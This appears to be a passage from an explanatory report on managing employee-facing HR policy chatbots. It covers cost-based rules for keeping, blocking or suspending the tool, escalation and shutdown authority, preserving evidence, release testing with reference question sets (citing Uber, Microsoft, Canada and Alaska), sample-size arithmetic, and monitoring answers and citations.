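AskHR's recovery is poor evidence that a chatbot with many errors will improve if the employer keeps it, because AskHR had a different problem from MyCity's. Its score fell soon after employees lost their access to people, and IBM has not published how many answers were wrong. The recovery better supports the view that unpopularity alone is no reason to withdraw a tool, especially when users can explain what they dislike.

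### When keeping the chatbot pays

An employer can estimate whether a chatbot is worth keeping from three numbers: the saving per answer (*s*), the loss per materially wrong answer (*h*) and the share of answers that are materially wrong (*p*). The average answer is worth *s* − *p* × *h*, so the chatbot is worth keeping as long as *p* is below *s* ÷ *h*. At the example company, this limit is 10 ÷ 500, or 2%.

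The company's error rate is exactly at this limit, but the errors may be concentrated in one subject. Suppose that employees ask 20 questions a week about parental leave and the chatbot gets them all wrong, which accounts for half of its 40 weekly errors. Blocking the subject would forgo $200 in savings (20 × $10) but avoid $10,000 in losses (20 × $500), leaving the company $9,800 a week better off. The error rate on the remaining 1,980 answers would be about 1%.

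Correcting the leave page would be worth $10,000 a week, and blocking the subject is worth $9,800. HR can therefore afford to keep the block in place while it checks its correction, since each extra week of blocking costs only $200 and lifting the block a week too early would cost $9,800.

The loss per wrong answer is usually the hardest number to estimate, and the best response depends on it. The figures below show the company's weekly gain or loss at different values of this number, with everything else unchanged.

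| Loss per wrong answer | Break-even error rate | Keep everything | Block parental leave | Suspend the chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | 10% | $16,000 gain | $17,800 gain | $0 |
| $500 | 2% | $0 | $9,800 gain | $0 |
| $1,000 | 1% | $20,000 loss | $200 loss | $0 |
| $5,000 | 0.2% | $180,000 loss | $80,200 loss | $0 |

Blocking questions about parental leave is better than doing nothing in all four cases. It is also better than suspending the chatbot if each wrong answer costs less than $990. At $990, the savings on the other subjects ($19,800) equal the losses from the 20 wrong answers that remain. Above that, the company should suspend the chatbot unless it can find and block the other errors too.

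A single average loss can be misleading, because a wrong answer about sharing customer data may cost far more than one about travel expenses. The company can apply the same rule to each subject separately. If a wrong answer about customer data cost $50,000, the rule would allow only one such error in 5,000 answers. At 20 questions a week, the chatbot would take nearly five years to give that many answers on the subject. The company could not realistically learn from experience that the chatbot was accurate enough, so it should block the subject from the start.

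The calculation leaves out the cost of running the chatbot, which lowers the acceptable error rate, and any loss of trust among staff who hear about a bad answer. Supporters and opponents of withdrawal disagree mainly about its assumption that employees who lose the chatbot will get the right answer somewhere else.

### The case against withdrawal

People in HR also give wrong answers, and these can be expensive, as when the London police officer lost his housing allowance and the former US Navy welder lost pension payments. These two cases do not show that human errors are as common as a chatbot's.

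If HR staff would get 1% of the same questions materially wrong, suspending the chatbot would prevent 40 errors a week and introduce 20. The company would avoid $10,000 in losses but forgo $20,000 in savings, so it should keep the chatbot. The decision therefore depends on how much more often the chatbot errs than the people who would replace it. In this example, suspension would save money only if the chatbot's error rate exceeded 3%.

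Supporters of withdrawal can reply that a chatbot's errors spread further than a person's. An HR officer who misremembers the notice period misleads only the people who ask that officer, and a colleague may notice the mistake. The example company's chatbot could repeat the same error 140 times in seven weeks. A single correction stops the chatbot's error everywhere, and logs can identify who received it, but this helps only after someone has discovered the error.

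Another objection to suspension is that employees who lose an official chatbot may turn to a public one, which has no access to the employer's internal rules. In the University of Melbourne and KPMG survey, free public tools were already more widely used than employers' own. If a public chatbot got half of the example company's policy questions materially wrong, moving only 80 of the 2,000 weekly questions to it would produce 40 errors (80 × 50%) and cancel the benefit of suspension.

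An Australian case shows the danger of relying on a chatbot's wrong answer, although it involved a public chatbot and a tribunal's filing details, not company policy. Inland Fireworks, a New South Wales company, asked ChatGPT how to challenge the seizure of A$80,000 worth of fireworks, according to Bureau of AI's *ChatGPT gave Inland Fireworks a wrong email address* (2026). ChatGPT gave the company the wrong email address, and the company sent its application there a day before the deadline. The commissioner refused to accept the application or allow more time, and the company faced a bill of more than A$100,000 for destroying the fireworks.

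None of this evidence measures how many employees switch to public chatbots when an employer withdraws its own. The survey counts existing use, and Inland Fireworks had not lost an official tool. The risk probably depends on what the employer offers instead. Staff who can reach an HR officer within a day have less reason to ask ChatGPT than staff who are told only that the chatbot has closed.

Employers can also use a chatbot that gives prewritten answers instead of writing its own. The chief information officer of Los Angeles told Offenhartz that the city closely curates the content of its public chatbots, which do not use large language models. The British government's HR Harry worked in a similar way. Such tools cover fewer questions, and their answers can still go out of date, but someone can read and approve every answer before staff see it.

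The objections are strongest against closing a whole chatbot because it gets one subject wrong. They are weak against blocking questions about parental leave at the example company, where every answer on the subject is wrong and HR knows the new rule. They would also have been weak in New York, where the official web pages the chatbot drew on remained available.

### Who may switch the chatbot off

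Incident escalation means reporting an error to those who can correct it, warn affected staff or switch the tool off. It fails if employees don't know whom to tell, or if the person they tell has no power to act. NIST advises organisations to set specific criteria for deactivation and to refer incidents that meet them to whoever is responsible for managing risk. The example company could arrange escalation as follows.

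| What someone discovers | Who must hear of it | What that person may order |
|---|---|---|
| One materially wrong answer | The owner of the policy, on the same day | Correct the page, warn staff or block the subject |
| Errors on several subjects, or one that could cause a serious loss | The head of risk, immediately | Suspend the chatbot |
| No adequate remedy by an agreed date | The executive who pays for the chatbot | End it |

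The owner of the leave policy should not need permission to stop the chatbot from answering leave questions. A mistaken block costs the company $200 a week, but if the errors are real and staff ask about leave five days a week, each day spent waiting for approval costs about $2,000. Suspending the whole tool costs more, so it makes sense for someone more senior to decide. The head of risk should be independent of the team that built the chatbot and have a deputy who can act in their absence.

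Before switching off a chatbot, the company should find out what else depends on it. IBM says its AskHR tool handles around 80 automated tasks, including vacation requests and payroll access. Shutting down such a tool because of wrong policy answers could also stop employees from booking leave. The company can avoid this if the developers can disable the answers and keep the tasks running.

### Preserving the evidence and warning staff

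The company should save its records before it changes or deletes anything. It may have a legal duty to preserve logs, and it needs them to find the cause of the wrong answer. NIST recommends preserving material for forensic, regulatory and legal review. For a policy chatbot, this means the conversations, the retrieved passages, the standing instructions, the model version and a copy of the index that still contains the old page.

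The Australian government's Digital Transformation Agency requires agencies to keep records of a retired AI system and to shut down and wipe the servers it used. Its *Statement 41* puts the duty to keep records first. This order matters because a technical team that wiped the servers first could destroy the only list of employees who had received the wrong answer.

Once HR has saved the logs, it should look for those employees by searching for every answer that drew on the old page. A search for "parental leave" would miss the person who asked about a baby due in September. After seven weeks there could be up to 140 such answers, few enough for HR to check by hand. If the logs do not identify users, the company will have to write to all staff.

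The message should state the wrong answer, the correct rule and what to do next. It should go out before the company has finished investigating the cause, because delay can do harm. The employee who asked on 14 June had until 3 July to apply. If HR discovered the error on 28 June and wrote the same day, the employee could still meet the deadline. If employees have already missed the deadline because of the chatbot, HR can accept the old notice period, which removes most of the loss and probably most of the grounds for a claim.

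New York does not appear to have made a comparable effort for the business owners who used MyCity. In its closing notice, the city told users where to find city information but did not warn them that following the chatbot's earlier answers might have been illegal. Users of a public website are harder to identify than employees, but the city could have listed in the notice the subjects the chatbot had got wrong.

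### Offering a substitute

On the day the chatbot closes, employees need to know where to take their questions. NIST advises organisations to prepare a communication plan that gives the reasons for a deactivation, alternative processes and contact details. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Statement 40* requires Australian government agencies to tell employees the reasons, the timetable and the alternatives.

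The substitute must also handle the number of questions. If each takes an HR officer ten minutes, the example company's 2,000 weekly questions would require about 333 hours of work, or more than eight full-time staff. The 20 questions about parental leave would take less than three and a half hours, so any HR desk could answer them if the chatbot were blocked on that subject alone. But a company that has moved its HR staff to other work may be unable to suspend the whole chatbot for long.

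Companies have reason to plan a substitute for the chatbot before launch. IBM closed its HR phone line and email address when it made AskHR compulsory, so withdrawing the chatbot would have meant reopening them. A company can limit this problem by keeping a small HR desk for urgent or costly questions and a searchable page of approved answers to the most common ones. HR must also correct the source documents, since employees who go back to searching the intranet may otherwise find the same outdated leave page.

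### Conditions for return

In its playbook, NIST advises organisations to investigate the root cause of a deactivation and set their own criteria for putting the system back into use. Components that cannot meet those criteria should stay out of service.

For parental leave at the example company, HR would have to confirm that no copy of the old rule remains in the index unless it is clearly labelled with the date the rule stopped applying. The chatbot would then have to answer a set of leave questions correctly in a release test, including some that do not use the word "leave". The policy's owner, not the developers, would approve the answers. Someone would also have to find out why the old page stayed in the index when HR published the new one. Otherwise, an outdated page could also stay in the index the next time the expenses policy changes.

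A suspension should have an end date as well as conditions, because a chatbot can otherwise remain neither in service nor withdrawn for years. If it has not met the conditions by that date, the company should end it or restrict it to the subjects on which it has passed. MyCity had no date or plan for leaving beta testing, so the city could keep describing the chatbot's errors as part of a test while the public relied on its answers.

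## Testing a policy chatbot before release

The example company can also run a release test like the parental leave one before launch, when the only consequence of a wrong answer is the time needed to correct it. The main tool is a reference test set, a fixed list of questions with answers approved by the policy owners. Testers ask the chatbot each question and compare its reply with the approved answer.

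An employer has to write this test itself, because no public benchmark covers its rules. The Canadian government has a similar problem. In *Towards Custom AI Benchmarking for the Government of Canada*, Bernier-Colborne, Gauthier and Vajjala (2026) judge existing benchmarks inadequate for choosing the government's AI systems, and they are building a bilingual benchmark instead.

### Building the test set

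The best test questions are ones employees have already sent to the HR desk or typed into the intranet's search box. A developer who writes questions while reading a policy tends to borrow its wording, which makes retrieval easier than it will be in practice. For example, a developer might write "How much notice must I give before parental leave?", which closely resembles the leave page, when an employee might ask "My baby is due in September, when do I tell my manager?"

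Common subjects are a sensible place to start. Microsoft's *The case for AI in employee assistance* describes a set of "golden prompts" with expected answers, covering the 20 or so topics that generate up to 80% of employees' queries. But a set limited to common topics might omit parental leave, which accounts for only 1% of questions at the example company. The company therefore needs to add rare subjects on which a wrong answer is expensive. *Prepare test questions*, a help page from the HR software maker Sage, notes that long policies may also need more questions than short ones.

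The owner of each policy should write the approved answer from everything they know about the rules, not just the page the chatbot uses. At Thoughtworks, an answer copied from the regional sabbatical page would have left out the notice rule, and the chatbot's incomplete reply would have passed. Approved answers can also go out of date. If HR raises the notice period to 60 days but leaves 30 in the test set, the test will pass the old answer and fail the correct one.

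The set should include several kinds of question.

| Kind of question | Example | Correct response |
|---|---|---|
| A real question in an employee's own words | "My baby is due in September, when do I tell my manager?" | At least 60 days before the leave starts |
| The same question from different staff | Employees in London and Dublin, and a contractor, ask about carer's leave | The rule for each person's country and contract |
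| A question with no answer in the documents | "How much notice do I give for adoption leave?", when only birth parents have a page | The chatbot has no rule on this, and the HR desk can help |
| A question that combines policies | "I joined five months ago. Can I take parental leave in September on full pay?" | The rules on notice, length of service and pay, applied together |
| An unclear question | "How do I request time off?" | A question about which kind of leave the employee means |

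Testers also need to ask the questions from different accounts. Microsoft advises customers of its Employee Self-Service Agent, an assistant for HR, IT and office questions, to add variants of the test questions for different regions and roles, and to choose which user profiles to test with. A profile determines which documents the assistant can open and what information it has about the person asking. An HR administrator who tests a chatbot only from their own account may get correct answers from pages that ordinary staff can't see.

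Test questions that the documents don't answer should closely resemble ones they do. In a demonstration of AI Answers, a public chatbot that the Canadian government is developing, a product manager asked whether Santa Claus was real. The chatbot replied that government websites did not contain an answer, according to the Canada School of Public Service's *The AI Answers Solution, by Employment and Social Development Canada* (2026). It is much harder for a chatbot to decline a question about adoption leave when it has retrieved a page about birth parents. Questions that combine several rules are just as necessary, since COPAL found that models that apply each rule correctly often fail when several apply at once.

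Microsoft's testing tool can score how closely a reply matches the meaning of the expected answer. In the company's examples, an answer needs a similarity score of 70 to pass on a question about reporting a suspicious email, 50 on a complaint of harassment and 100 on a request to disable security monitoring. A reply that states a notice period of 30 days instead of 60 could still be similar enough to pass. It is safer for the policy's owner to list the facts that a correct answer must contain, such as "60 days" and the name of the form, and any statement that would make it wrong.

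Microsoft tested the agent, which covers company policy, on its own staff before selling it to others. According to Microsoft, HR staff reviewed prompts and responses by hand and rated them for accuracy. The company released the agent first in the United Kingdom and Canada, then in India, then in the United States and elsewhere. It eventually reached more than 300,000 employees and vendors in 103 countries and regions. Staff in one country could therefore find errors before the agent reached the next, though developers learn little from a release in Canada about the agent's answers on Indian leave rules.

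Microsoft has not published how many answers its HR staff rated or what share passed. It reports that employees were "25% more likely to get an accurate response" than with its existing systems, which could mean a rise from 40% to 50% or from 76% to 95%. The main measures it lists for the agent include satisfaction, cost savings and support tickets avoided, which can include cases where an employee believed a wrong answer. The list does not include accuracy, unless that is part of what Microsoft calls "reliability".

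### Scoring retrieval and writing separately

Developers cannot tell from a single score for each answer whether to fix the retrieval or the summary. Red Hat's team spent a long time looking for the fault in the wrong part of an internal assistant, which helped sales staff and did not answer policy questions. According to Andrea Hudson, Red Hat's program manager, engineers checked the assistant's summaries against the retrieved material and found them accurate. Business staff found that the assistant had retrieved the wrong material, such as a slide deck for an industry the user had not asked about.

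Both groups were right, but the team did not measure retrieval and summarising separately. It blamed the type of document, then the labels, then the way the company managed its content. It tried new filters and different questions, but each helped only slightly. Eventually it concluded that basic RAG could not handle so many dense, similar documents. Hudson thinks the team might have moved faster if it had tested the two stages separately.

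To score retrieval and writing separately, the policy's owner records which passages each test question needs. The retrieval score is the share of questions for which all of those passages reach the model. Among those questions, the writing score is the share that the model answers correctly.

Suppose the example company tests its chatbot on 200 questions. The chatbot retrieves the right passages for 180 of them (a retrieval score of 90%), and the model answers 171 of those 180 correctly (a writing score of 95%). For the other 20 questions, the model accurately summarises the wrong passages. A groundedness check would pass 191 answers (95.5%), although only 171 (85.5%) are correct. A better language model could fix at most nine of the 29 errors unless it also detected that the passages were wrong.

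| Did the required passages reach the model? | Does the answer match what it received? | Is the answer correct? | Likely fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | None |
| No | Yes | No | Search, chunking or a missing document |
| Yes | No | No | The model or its instructions |
| Yes | Yes | No | The document or the approved answer |

Developers can check the cause of a wrong answer by giving the model the relevant passages directly. If it then answers correctly, they should work on retrieval. If the passages are wrong or omit a rule, the policy's owner has to correct them, because changing the software won't fix the policy.

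### Uber's Genie

Uber's test of Genie is the closest public example of an employer finding an internal policy chatbot unfit before a wider release. Genie answers employees' questions in the workplace messaging service Slack. Uber launched it in September 2023, and by October 2024 it had answered more than 70,000 questions in 154 channels, according to *Genie* (Zhu, Fu and Li, 2024). Many of these were technical questions from engineers. Uber reported a "helpfulness rate" of 48.9%, based on users marking answers with buttons such as "resolved" or "not helpful".

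Uber then considered using Genie in all its channels on engineering security and privacy, where bad advice could expose data. Engineers ask about company policy there, such as how long to keep data and who may share it. *Enhanced Agentic-RAG* (Chakraborty, Settles and Raghavendra, 2025) describes how specialists wrote more than 100 test questions, drawing on their experience answering engineers. The team connected Genie to more than 40 policy documents and ran the test. Many answers were incomplete or inaccurate, or lacked the right detail from the documents. The specialists judged the quality too low for a broader release.

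One cause was how the software read the documents. The policies were PDF files, some with tables that had nested cells and ran to more than five pages. When the software extracted the text, many cells lost their connection to their row and column. A hypothetical cell containing "90 days" might end up in a chunk that doesn't show whether it applies to customer records or server logs. Retrieval could then miss the cell, or the model could apply it to the wrong kind of data.

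The team tried several other PDF readers, but none worked for every document. It moved the policies to Google Docs and wrote its own software to extract them. A language model rebuilt each table in a consistent format, and labels kept the table whole when the software cut the document into chunks. The team also added summaries, keywords and likely questions to help the search find the right passage.

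It then changed how Genie looked for an answer. Many of the policies differed only in small ways, such as the rules for different roles or countries, so similarity search often confused them. The new version worked in five steps:

1. A language model clarified a vague question or split a complex one into simpler parts.
2. Another step chose the policy documents most likely to contain the answer.
3. Two searches ran within those documents, one by meaning and one by matching words.
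4. The software removed duplicate passages and put the rest back in their original order.
5. A language model wrote the answer.

At first, specialists took weeks to assess each experiment. The team then had them review a set of answers once, and used a language model to score later versions from 0 to 5 against the specialists' responses. This cut assessment to minutes, but language models also make scoring mistakes, so their scores need to be checked against people's.

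Uber reports that after it rebuilt its chatbot Genie, the share of acceptable answers rose by 27% and incorrect advice fell by 60%. Both figures are relative, and Uber has not published the underlying shares from before or after the rebuild. A 60% reduction could be a fall from 5% of answers to 2% or from 30% to 12%, so readers cannot tell from these results whether the new Genie was accurate enough for security advice.

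The final share of acceptable answers cannot exceed 100%, so a 27% relative increase means the original share was at most about 79% (100 ÷ 1.27), and more than a fifth of the original answers were unacceptable. If every answer counted as either acceptable or incorrect, the two figures together would imply that incorrect answers fell from about 31% to about 12%. Uber's categories probably were not that simple, because some answers were incomplete rather than incorrect.

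The improvement may also be smaller in everyday use. Chakraborty and colleagues measured it on the specialists' test set and do not mention a second set that the developers had not used. If a team keeps adjusting a chatbot until it does better on the same 100 questions, some of the improvement may be specific to those questions. The example company could avoid this by never showing the developers a third of its questions and using that third for the final decision.

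Even so, the test revealed the weaknesses before Genie gave security advice in all the channels, and it gave the team a reason to repair the documents as well as the software. By May 2025 Uber was extending the new version to more channels. Uber also reported that its specialists had less work, but gave no figure.

### The Canadian government's AI Answers

Canada has published more test figures for its AI Answers tool than Uber or Microsoft have for theirs. AI Answers is a public tool that uses government web pages to answer questions about federal services, and most questions have been about immigration, benefits and taxes, not company policy. In the first trial, in June and July 2025, people asked it 1,763 questions. The Canadian Digital Service's *AI Answers* reports that experts scored the answers to 800 of these and found 95% of the English answers and 94% of the French ones accurate.

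The number of answers scored in the first trial is uncertain. A later account from the Government of Canada (2025) repeats the figure of 800 but also puts the share scored at 13%, which would be about 230 answers. The smaller number fits the account's totals better. It reports that experts evaluated 30% of 7,851 questions across three trials, or about 2,355, and the second and third trials account for 2,149 of these, which leaves about 200 for the first. If the scored answers were a random sample, an error rate of 6% would have a margin of about 1.6 percentage points either way with 800 answers, but about 3 points with 230.

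For an employer, the remaining errors are the most important part of the result, but the government has not published a breakdown of them by cause or seriousness. Its published figures do show that "accurate" covered a wide range of answers. In the first trial, only 66% of answers were fully correct and useful, 28% fell in between, and 6% were wrong. In the second, 80.5% were fully correct, 14.5% fell in between, and 5% were wrong.

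Some of the shortcomings were minor. In the third trial, the most common criticism of answers that needed improvement was that they linked to a general page instead of the exact one. The published figures do not separate poor links, which waste time but rarely make an answer materially wrong, from omitted deadlines, which often do.

Other problems began in the source pages. Experts at Employment and Social Development Canada found outdated instructions for submitting forms, and those at the Treasury Board Secretariat found missing information and unclear instructions. The Secretariat's pages in the trial covered public servants' pay and pensions, so they were the part of AI Answers most like an internal policy chatbot. The experts found these faults while marking answers, so a reference test can also reveal problems in the documents.

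Errors were slightly more common in answers to follow-up questions. A test set of only single questions would miss these errors, so the test set should include short conversations, such as a question about parental leave followed by "And if I'm part-time?"

Across the three trials, accuracy rose from 94% to 95% and then 96.7%, while the share of positive user feedback fell from 88% to 77% and then 65%. The pages and subjects changed between trials, so the fall does not mean that the tool got worse, though an employer that relied on ratings alone might have concluded that it had. In its guidance, the Government of Canada (2026) tells departments to judge such tools by whether they solve people's problems and how accurate their answers are, not just by how many people use them.

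The government kept involving experts as the trials grew. By July 2026, specialists from 15 departments had scored at least 30% of the answers across four trials, according to FWD50's *Build experts into AI. Don't bolt audits on* (2026). This spreads the work among people who know each subject, which a central AI team could not do alone.

The example company needs 98% accuracy to break even, so 95% would still be too low if all the errors were material. Many of the Canadian errors may have been less serious, so a test needs to record how serious each wrong answer is, as well as the total number.

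Testers can also use a test set to compare a chatbot with its alternatives. The AI Answers team found that ChatGPT scored about 56% on a standard set of questions about Canadian government services. The example company should also give its questions to HR staff, because the case for the chatbot depends partly on how often the people it would replace give wrong answers.

### How many questions are enough

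A chatbot can pass a short test by luck. If it gets 2% of answers materially wrong, the example company's break-even rate, the chance that it answers *n* randomly chosen questions without a material error is 0.98ⁿ. This is 36% for 50 questions and about 5% for 150.

The same reasoning shows how high the error rate, *p*, could be after a test of *n* questions finds no errors. By convention, statisticians look for the rate at which a clean result would occur only 5% of the time:

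(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3 ÷ *n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. The upper limit on the error rate is about 6% after 50 questions without an error, and about 2% after 150.

The rule also applies to reassuring statements about rare failures. Experts found no harmful responses in the first Canadian trial, but the true rate could still have been almost 0.4% if they reviewed 800 answers, or 1.3% if they reviewed 230.

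To show with the same confidence that the error rate is no higher than 2%, the company needs about 150 questions if the chatbot makes no errors, 240 if it makes one and 315 if it makes two. It should choose the number of questions and the pass mark before the test. Otherwise, it could keep adding questions until the result looked good enough.

Requiring zero errors can also lead a company to reject a worthwhile chatbot. One with an error rate of 1%, half the break-even rate, would answer all 150 questions correctly only 22% of the time, so it would fail nearly four tests out of five. A longer test that allows a few errors is fairer, but someone has to mark more answers.

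This arithmetic works only if the questions are a random sample of what employees ask. A reference test set deliberately contains difficult questions, past failures and rare subjects, so its error rate can be much higher than in daily use. The company needs a separate random sample of real questions to estimate the overall rate. Asking each of 50 questions three times doesn't produce a sample of 150, although repetition helps find inconsistent answers like those the auditors got from MyCity.

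Alaska's courts found that even 91 test questions were too many to keep reviewing for AVA, their public chatbot that helps people with probate, the legal process of passing on a dead person's property. In early tests with those questions, AVA inferred incorrect legal principles, according to the Cyberjustice Laboratory's *AI as a Gateway to Justice*. When asked where to get legal help, it suggested the alumni network of a law school in Alaska, according to NBC News' *Alaska's court system built an AI chatbot. It didn’t go smoothly* (2026), but the state has no law school.

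A person had to check every answer, and the team eventually cut the list to 16 questions. Court Leader's Advantage's *February 17th, 2026, Court Leader’s Advantage Podcast Episode* (2026) gives the number as 15. The shorter list combined questions AVA had got wrong, complicated questions, and basic questions the team expected people to ask often. The courts had planned to finish the project in three months, but it took more than 15 months, and they released AVA in January 2026.

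The expensive part of testing was the time of people who knew probate law well enough to mark the answers. Under one set-up, the computing for 20 questions cost about 11 cents, so a full run of 91 would have cost about 50 cents.

The short list is a reasonable way to check that old errors have not returned. It is too short to show that AVA meets the standard set by Stacey Marz, the courts' administrative director, who told NBC News that the chatbot needed to be "100% accurate". If a chatbot answered 2% of questions wrongly, a test of 16 randomly chosen questions would find no errors 72% of the time. AVA's questions were harder than a random sample, so a clean result is somewhat stronger evidence of accuracy, but how much stronger is unknown.

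The example company can probably afford more testing. If a policy owner needs five minutes to mark an answer, 150 answers take 12.5 hours. That time costs little compared with the $10,000 a week the company loses for each percentage point added to the error rate.

### Pass marks for each subject

A chatbot can have a high average score even if it gets every question on one subject wrong. Suppose 1% of employees' questions concern parental leave, and the company tests 300 questions in the same proportions as employees ask them. If the chatbot gets the three parental leave questions wrong and the other 297 right, it scores 99%, better than the 98% it needs to break even. In use, it would still give 20 wrong answers about parental leave every week, at a cost of $10,000. A test of 150 randomly chosen questions would have a 22% chance of including none about parental leave and so missing the problem.

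The company should test a minimum number of questions on every subject and report the results for each subject separately. One question is enough to reveal a subject on which every answer is wrong. Five questions have a 97% chance of revealing a subject on which half the answers are wrong (1 − 0.5⁵). For a chatbot that covers 40 subjects, that makes 200 questions. To estimate the overall error rate, the company has to weight each subject by how often employees ask about it. Otherwise parental leave, which makes up only 1% of real questions, would count for 2.5% of the estimate.

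Five questions are far too few for a subject on which a single error could be very expensive. Organisations have set different standards for accuracy. Marz wanted perfection, while the British government launched GOV.UK Chat, a public tool, in May 2026 after its assessed accuracy rose from 76% to 90%, according to Public Sector Network's *The model is not the service*. Neither standard is a good guide for other employers, because the right pass mark depends on the harm a wrong answer would do.

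The break-even error rate for a subject is *s* ÷ *h*, where *s* is the saving per answer and *h* is the loss per wrong answer. By the rule of three, the chatbot must answer about 3*h* ÷ *s* questions on the subject without an error to show that its error rate is below break-even. The figures below assume a saving of $10 per answer.

| Loss per wrong answer | Highest acceptable error rate | Questions needed without an error |
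|---|---|---|
| $100 | 10% | 30 |
| $500 | 2% | 150 |
| $5,000 | 0.2% | 1,500 |
| $50,000 | 0.02% | 15,000 |

The last row describes a subject such as sharing customer data. Nobody at the company could write 15,000 realistic, distinct questions about it, so the company has no practical way to show by testing that the chatbot's own answers are safe enough. Instead, the chatbot can give a fixed reply approved by the security team or pass the questions to a person. The company then needs to test only whether the chatbot recognises these questions, including indirect ones such as "Can I send the client list to a freelancer?"

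For subjects in the middle of the table, the company can choose certain questions that the chatbot must pass. One material error on any of them would keep that subject out of the release, whatever the overall score. Such an error would be good evidence that the subject was not ready, though passing would not prove that the error rate was below 0.2%.

The company also needs to repeat the test whenever it changes the documents, the instructions or the language model, as Microsoft advises. Tom Martin, who developed AVA, expects to retest it as suppliers retire old models. A policy change can also be used to check the test itself. If HR changes the approved answer on parental leave from 30 days to 60 before anyone updates the index, the chatbot should fail that question. If it still answers 30 and passes, the marking is too lenient.

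## Monitoring answers once the chatbot is in use

A release test shows how a chatbot performed with that day's policies, documents, model and questions, all of which can change later. The example company's chatbot could answer every question about parental leave notice correctly in May and get them all wrong in June, because HR raised the notice period on 1 June and left the old page in the index.

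Adding documents can change a chatbot's answers to questions unrelated to any rule change. In *Same Agent, Different Answers*, Ning and Li (2026) put 400 general-knowledge questions to a RAG system, first with one part of a web collection and then with all seven parts. The model and instructions stayed the same. The system answered each question twice with each collection, because language models often vary their answers even when nothing has changed. On 40 questions, both answers from the small collection agreed on one set of facts and both answers from the large collection agreed on another. Accuracy fell by only 1.5 percentage points, partly because corrected answers offset new errors. On a second set of 200 questions, only five answers changed this way. A staff index rarely grows sevenfold, so an employer's chatbot would probably change fewer answers, but the employer could still miss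 those changes by checking only the average score.

Suppliers also change their models. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) reports the views of about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten US agencies, gathered for NIST. Participants said it was hard to keep up with suppliers' rapid releases and to notice when a system's performance declines.

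Employees ask new questions whenever a company announces a new rule. Before a major announcement about returning to the office, Microsoft combined its approved material on the subject into one document for its employee assistant. Satisfaction with the assistant's answers about returning to the office rose from 85% to 98%, though this does not show how many answers were correct. A company that does not prepare this way may face hundreds of questions that its test set never covered.

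Usage figures are a poor guide to these failures. Microsoft's *Usage analytics for the Employee Self-Service agent* advises customers to treat repeated questions on one HR subject as a sign of an unclear policy or missing personal details. It interprets high usage with a high success rate as evidence that the assistant is reducing requests to HR. The old leave page could produce the same pattern, because employees get a clear but wrong answer and stop asking HR. Someone has to check the answers to find the error.

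### Expert review of sampled answers

The simplest check is for policy owners to read a random sample of answers each week. They can find any kind of error they recognise, including an outdated rule, a missing condition or a rule for the wrong country.

Random samples often miss rare subjects. Of the example company's 2,000 weekly answers, 20 concern parental leave, and all 20 are wrong. A weekly sample of 50 has about a 40% chance of including at least one of them (1 − 0.99⁵⁰). On average, the company needs about two and a half weekly samples to find the error (1 ÷ 0.4), and by then the chatbot has misinformed about 50 people (2.5 × 20). The chance that four samples in a row include no parental leave answer is about 13% (0.6⁴).

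A larger sample is more likely to include the error but takes much longer to review. At five minutes an answer, 50 answers take just over four hours. To have a 95% chance of finding the error in the first week, the company would need to review about 280 answers, which would take 23 hours.

Spreading the sample across subjects takes less work. If the chatbot covers 40 subjects, reviewers can read one answer on each and find the parental leave error in the first week, with ten fewer answers to mark. Finding an error takes longer when only some answers on a subject are wrong, with an average of two weeks if half are wrong. Software also has to sort the questions by subject, and it might not recognise "My baby is due in September" as a question about leave. The company still needs a random sample to estimate the chatbot's overall error rate.

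These figures are reliable only if reviewers know the current rule. A reviewer who checks only the cited page will find 30 days there and approve the answer.

### Automatic checks of citations

Software can check the citations in every answer, not just a sample. *EvidenT* (Kabra, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes such a check at Bloomberg, a financial data and news company. The paper is one of the few published studies of an internal assistant that answers questions about company policy, although staff also asked the assistant about products and technical problems.

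Bloomberg first ran a month's pilot of an ordinary RAG assistant. In that time, 55 employees in areas such as operations, legal, compliance and support asked about 4,000 questions. The assistant's instructions told it to answer only from the retrieved documents and to cite them, but its citations still failed in three ways:

- **Invented links:** The assistant cited plausible web addresses that were not among the pages it had retrieved.
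- **Citation drift:** It cited a real document that did not contain the text behind the answer.
- **Poor traceability:** It cited a suitable document, but employees struggled to find the relevant passage in a long page.

The researchers then built EvidenT, which checks the evidence before the assistant writes its answer:

1. The assistant retrieves documents from sources such as internal wikis and policy manuals.
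2. A language model copies the relevant passages word for word and records a link for each.
3. Software divides each passage into overlapping sequences of five words and calculates what share of them appear in the linked document.
4. If the share is above 70%, the software keeps the passage. If it is lower but above zero, the software keeps only the matching part. If nothing matches, it looks for the passage in the other retrieved documents and either corrects the link or discards the passage.
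5. The language model writes an answer from the remaining passages and cites a source for each sentence. When an employee clicks a citation, the source opens with the passage highlighted.

Suppose the model copies the ten-word sentence "Employees must give 30 days' notice before parental leave starts", which contains six five-word sequences. If the model miscopies 30 as 60, four of the six no longer match the page, so the overlap falls to 33% and the software cuts the part containing the wrong number. In a 40-word passage, the same mistake would affect at most five of 36 sequences. The overlap would be at least 86%, so the software would keep the whole passage with the wrong number in it. Models usually copy text accurately, so such mistakes are probably rare, but the check is weakest on the small details that matter most in a policy.

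Kabra and colleagues tested EvidenT on about 500 questions from the pilot, using a larger and a smaller Llama language model. They compared it with an ordinary prompt that asked for citations and with one that required a citation after every sentence.

| Share of answers | Model | Ordinary prompt | Citation after every sentence | EvidenT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cited at least one document that experts had approved | Larger | 73% | 71% | 93% |
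| | Smaller | 52% | 47% | 77% |
| Cited a page the assistant had not retrieved | Larger | 18% | 23% | 0% |
| | Smaller | 31% | 54% | 0% |

Simply demanding more citations made the results worse, especially with the smaller model. EvidenT eliminated citations to unretrieved pages in the test. By the rule of three, the true rate of such citations is probably below 0.6% (3 ÷ 500).

The researchers call the first measure groundedness, but their definition is less strict than the usual one. An answer passes if it cites one document that experts considered sufficient to answer the question, even if one of the answer's statements has no support. The study does not report how many answers were correct.

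The 70% threshold is a compromise between removing unsupported passages and keeping answers complete. With the larger model, it reduced the share of partly unsupported passages from 10.7% to 0.6% and kept 91% of all passages. A 90% threshold reduced that share to 0.2% but kept only 81%. A stricter check could make answers less complete because a discarded passage may contain a condition the employee needs. EvidenT also increased the average response time from about 10 seconds to 12.

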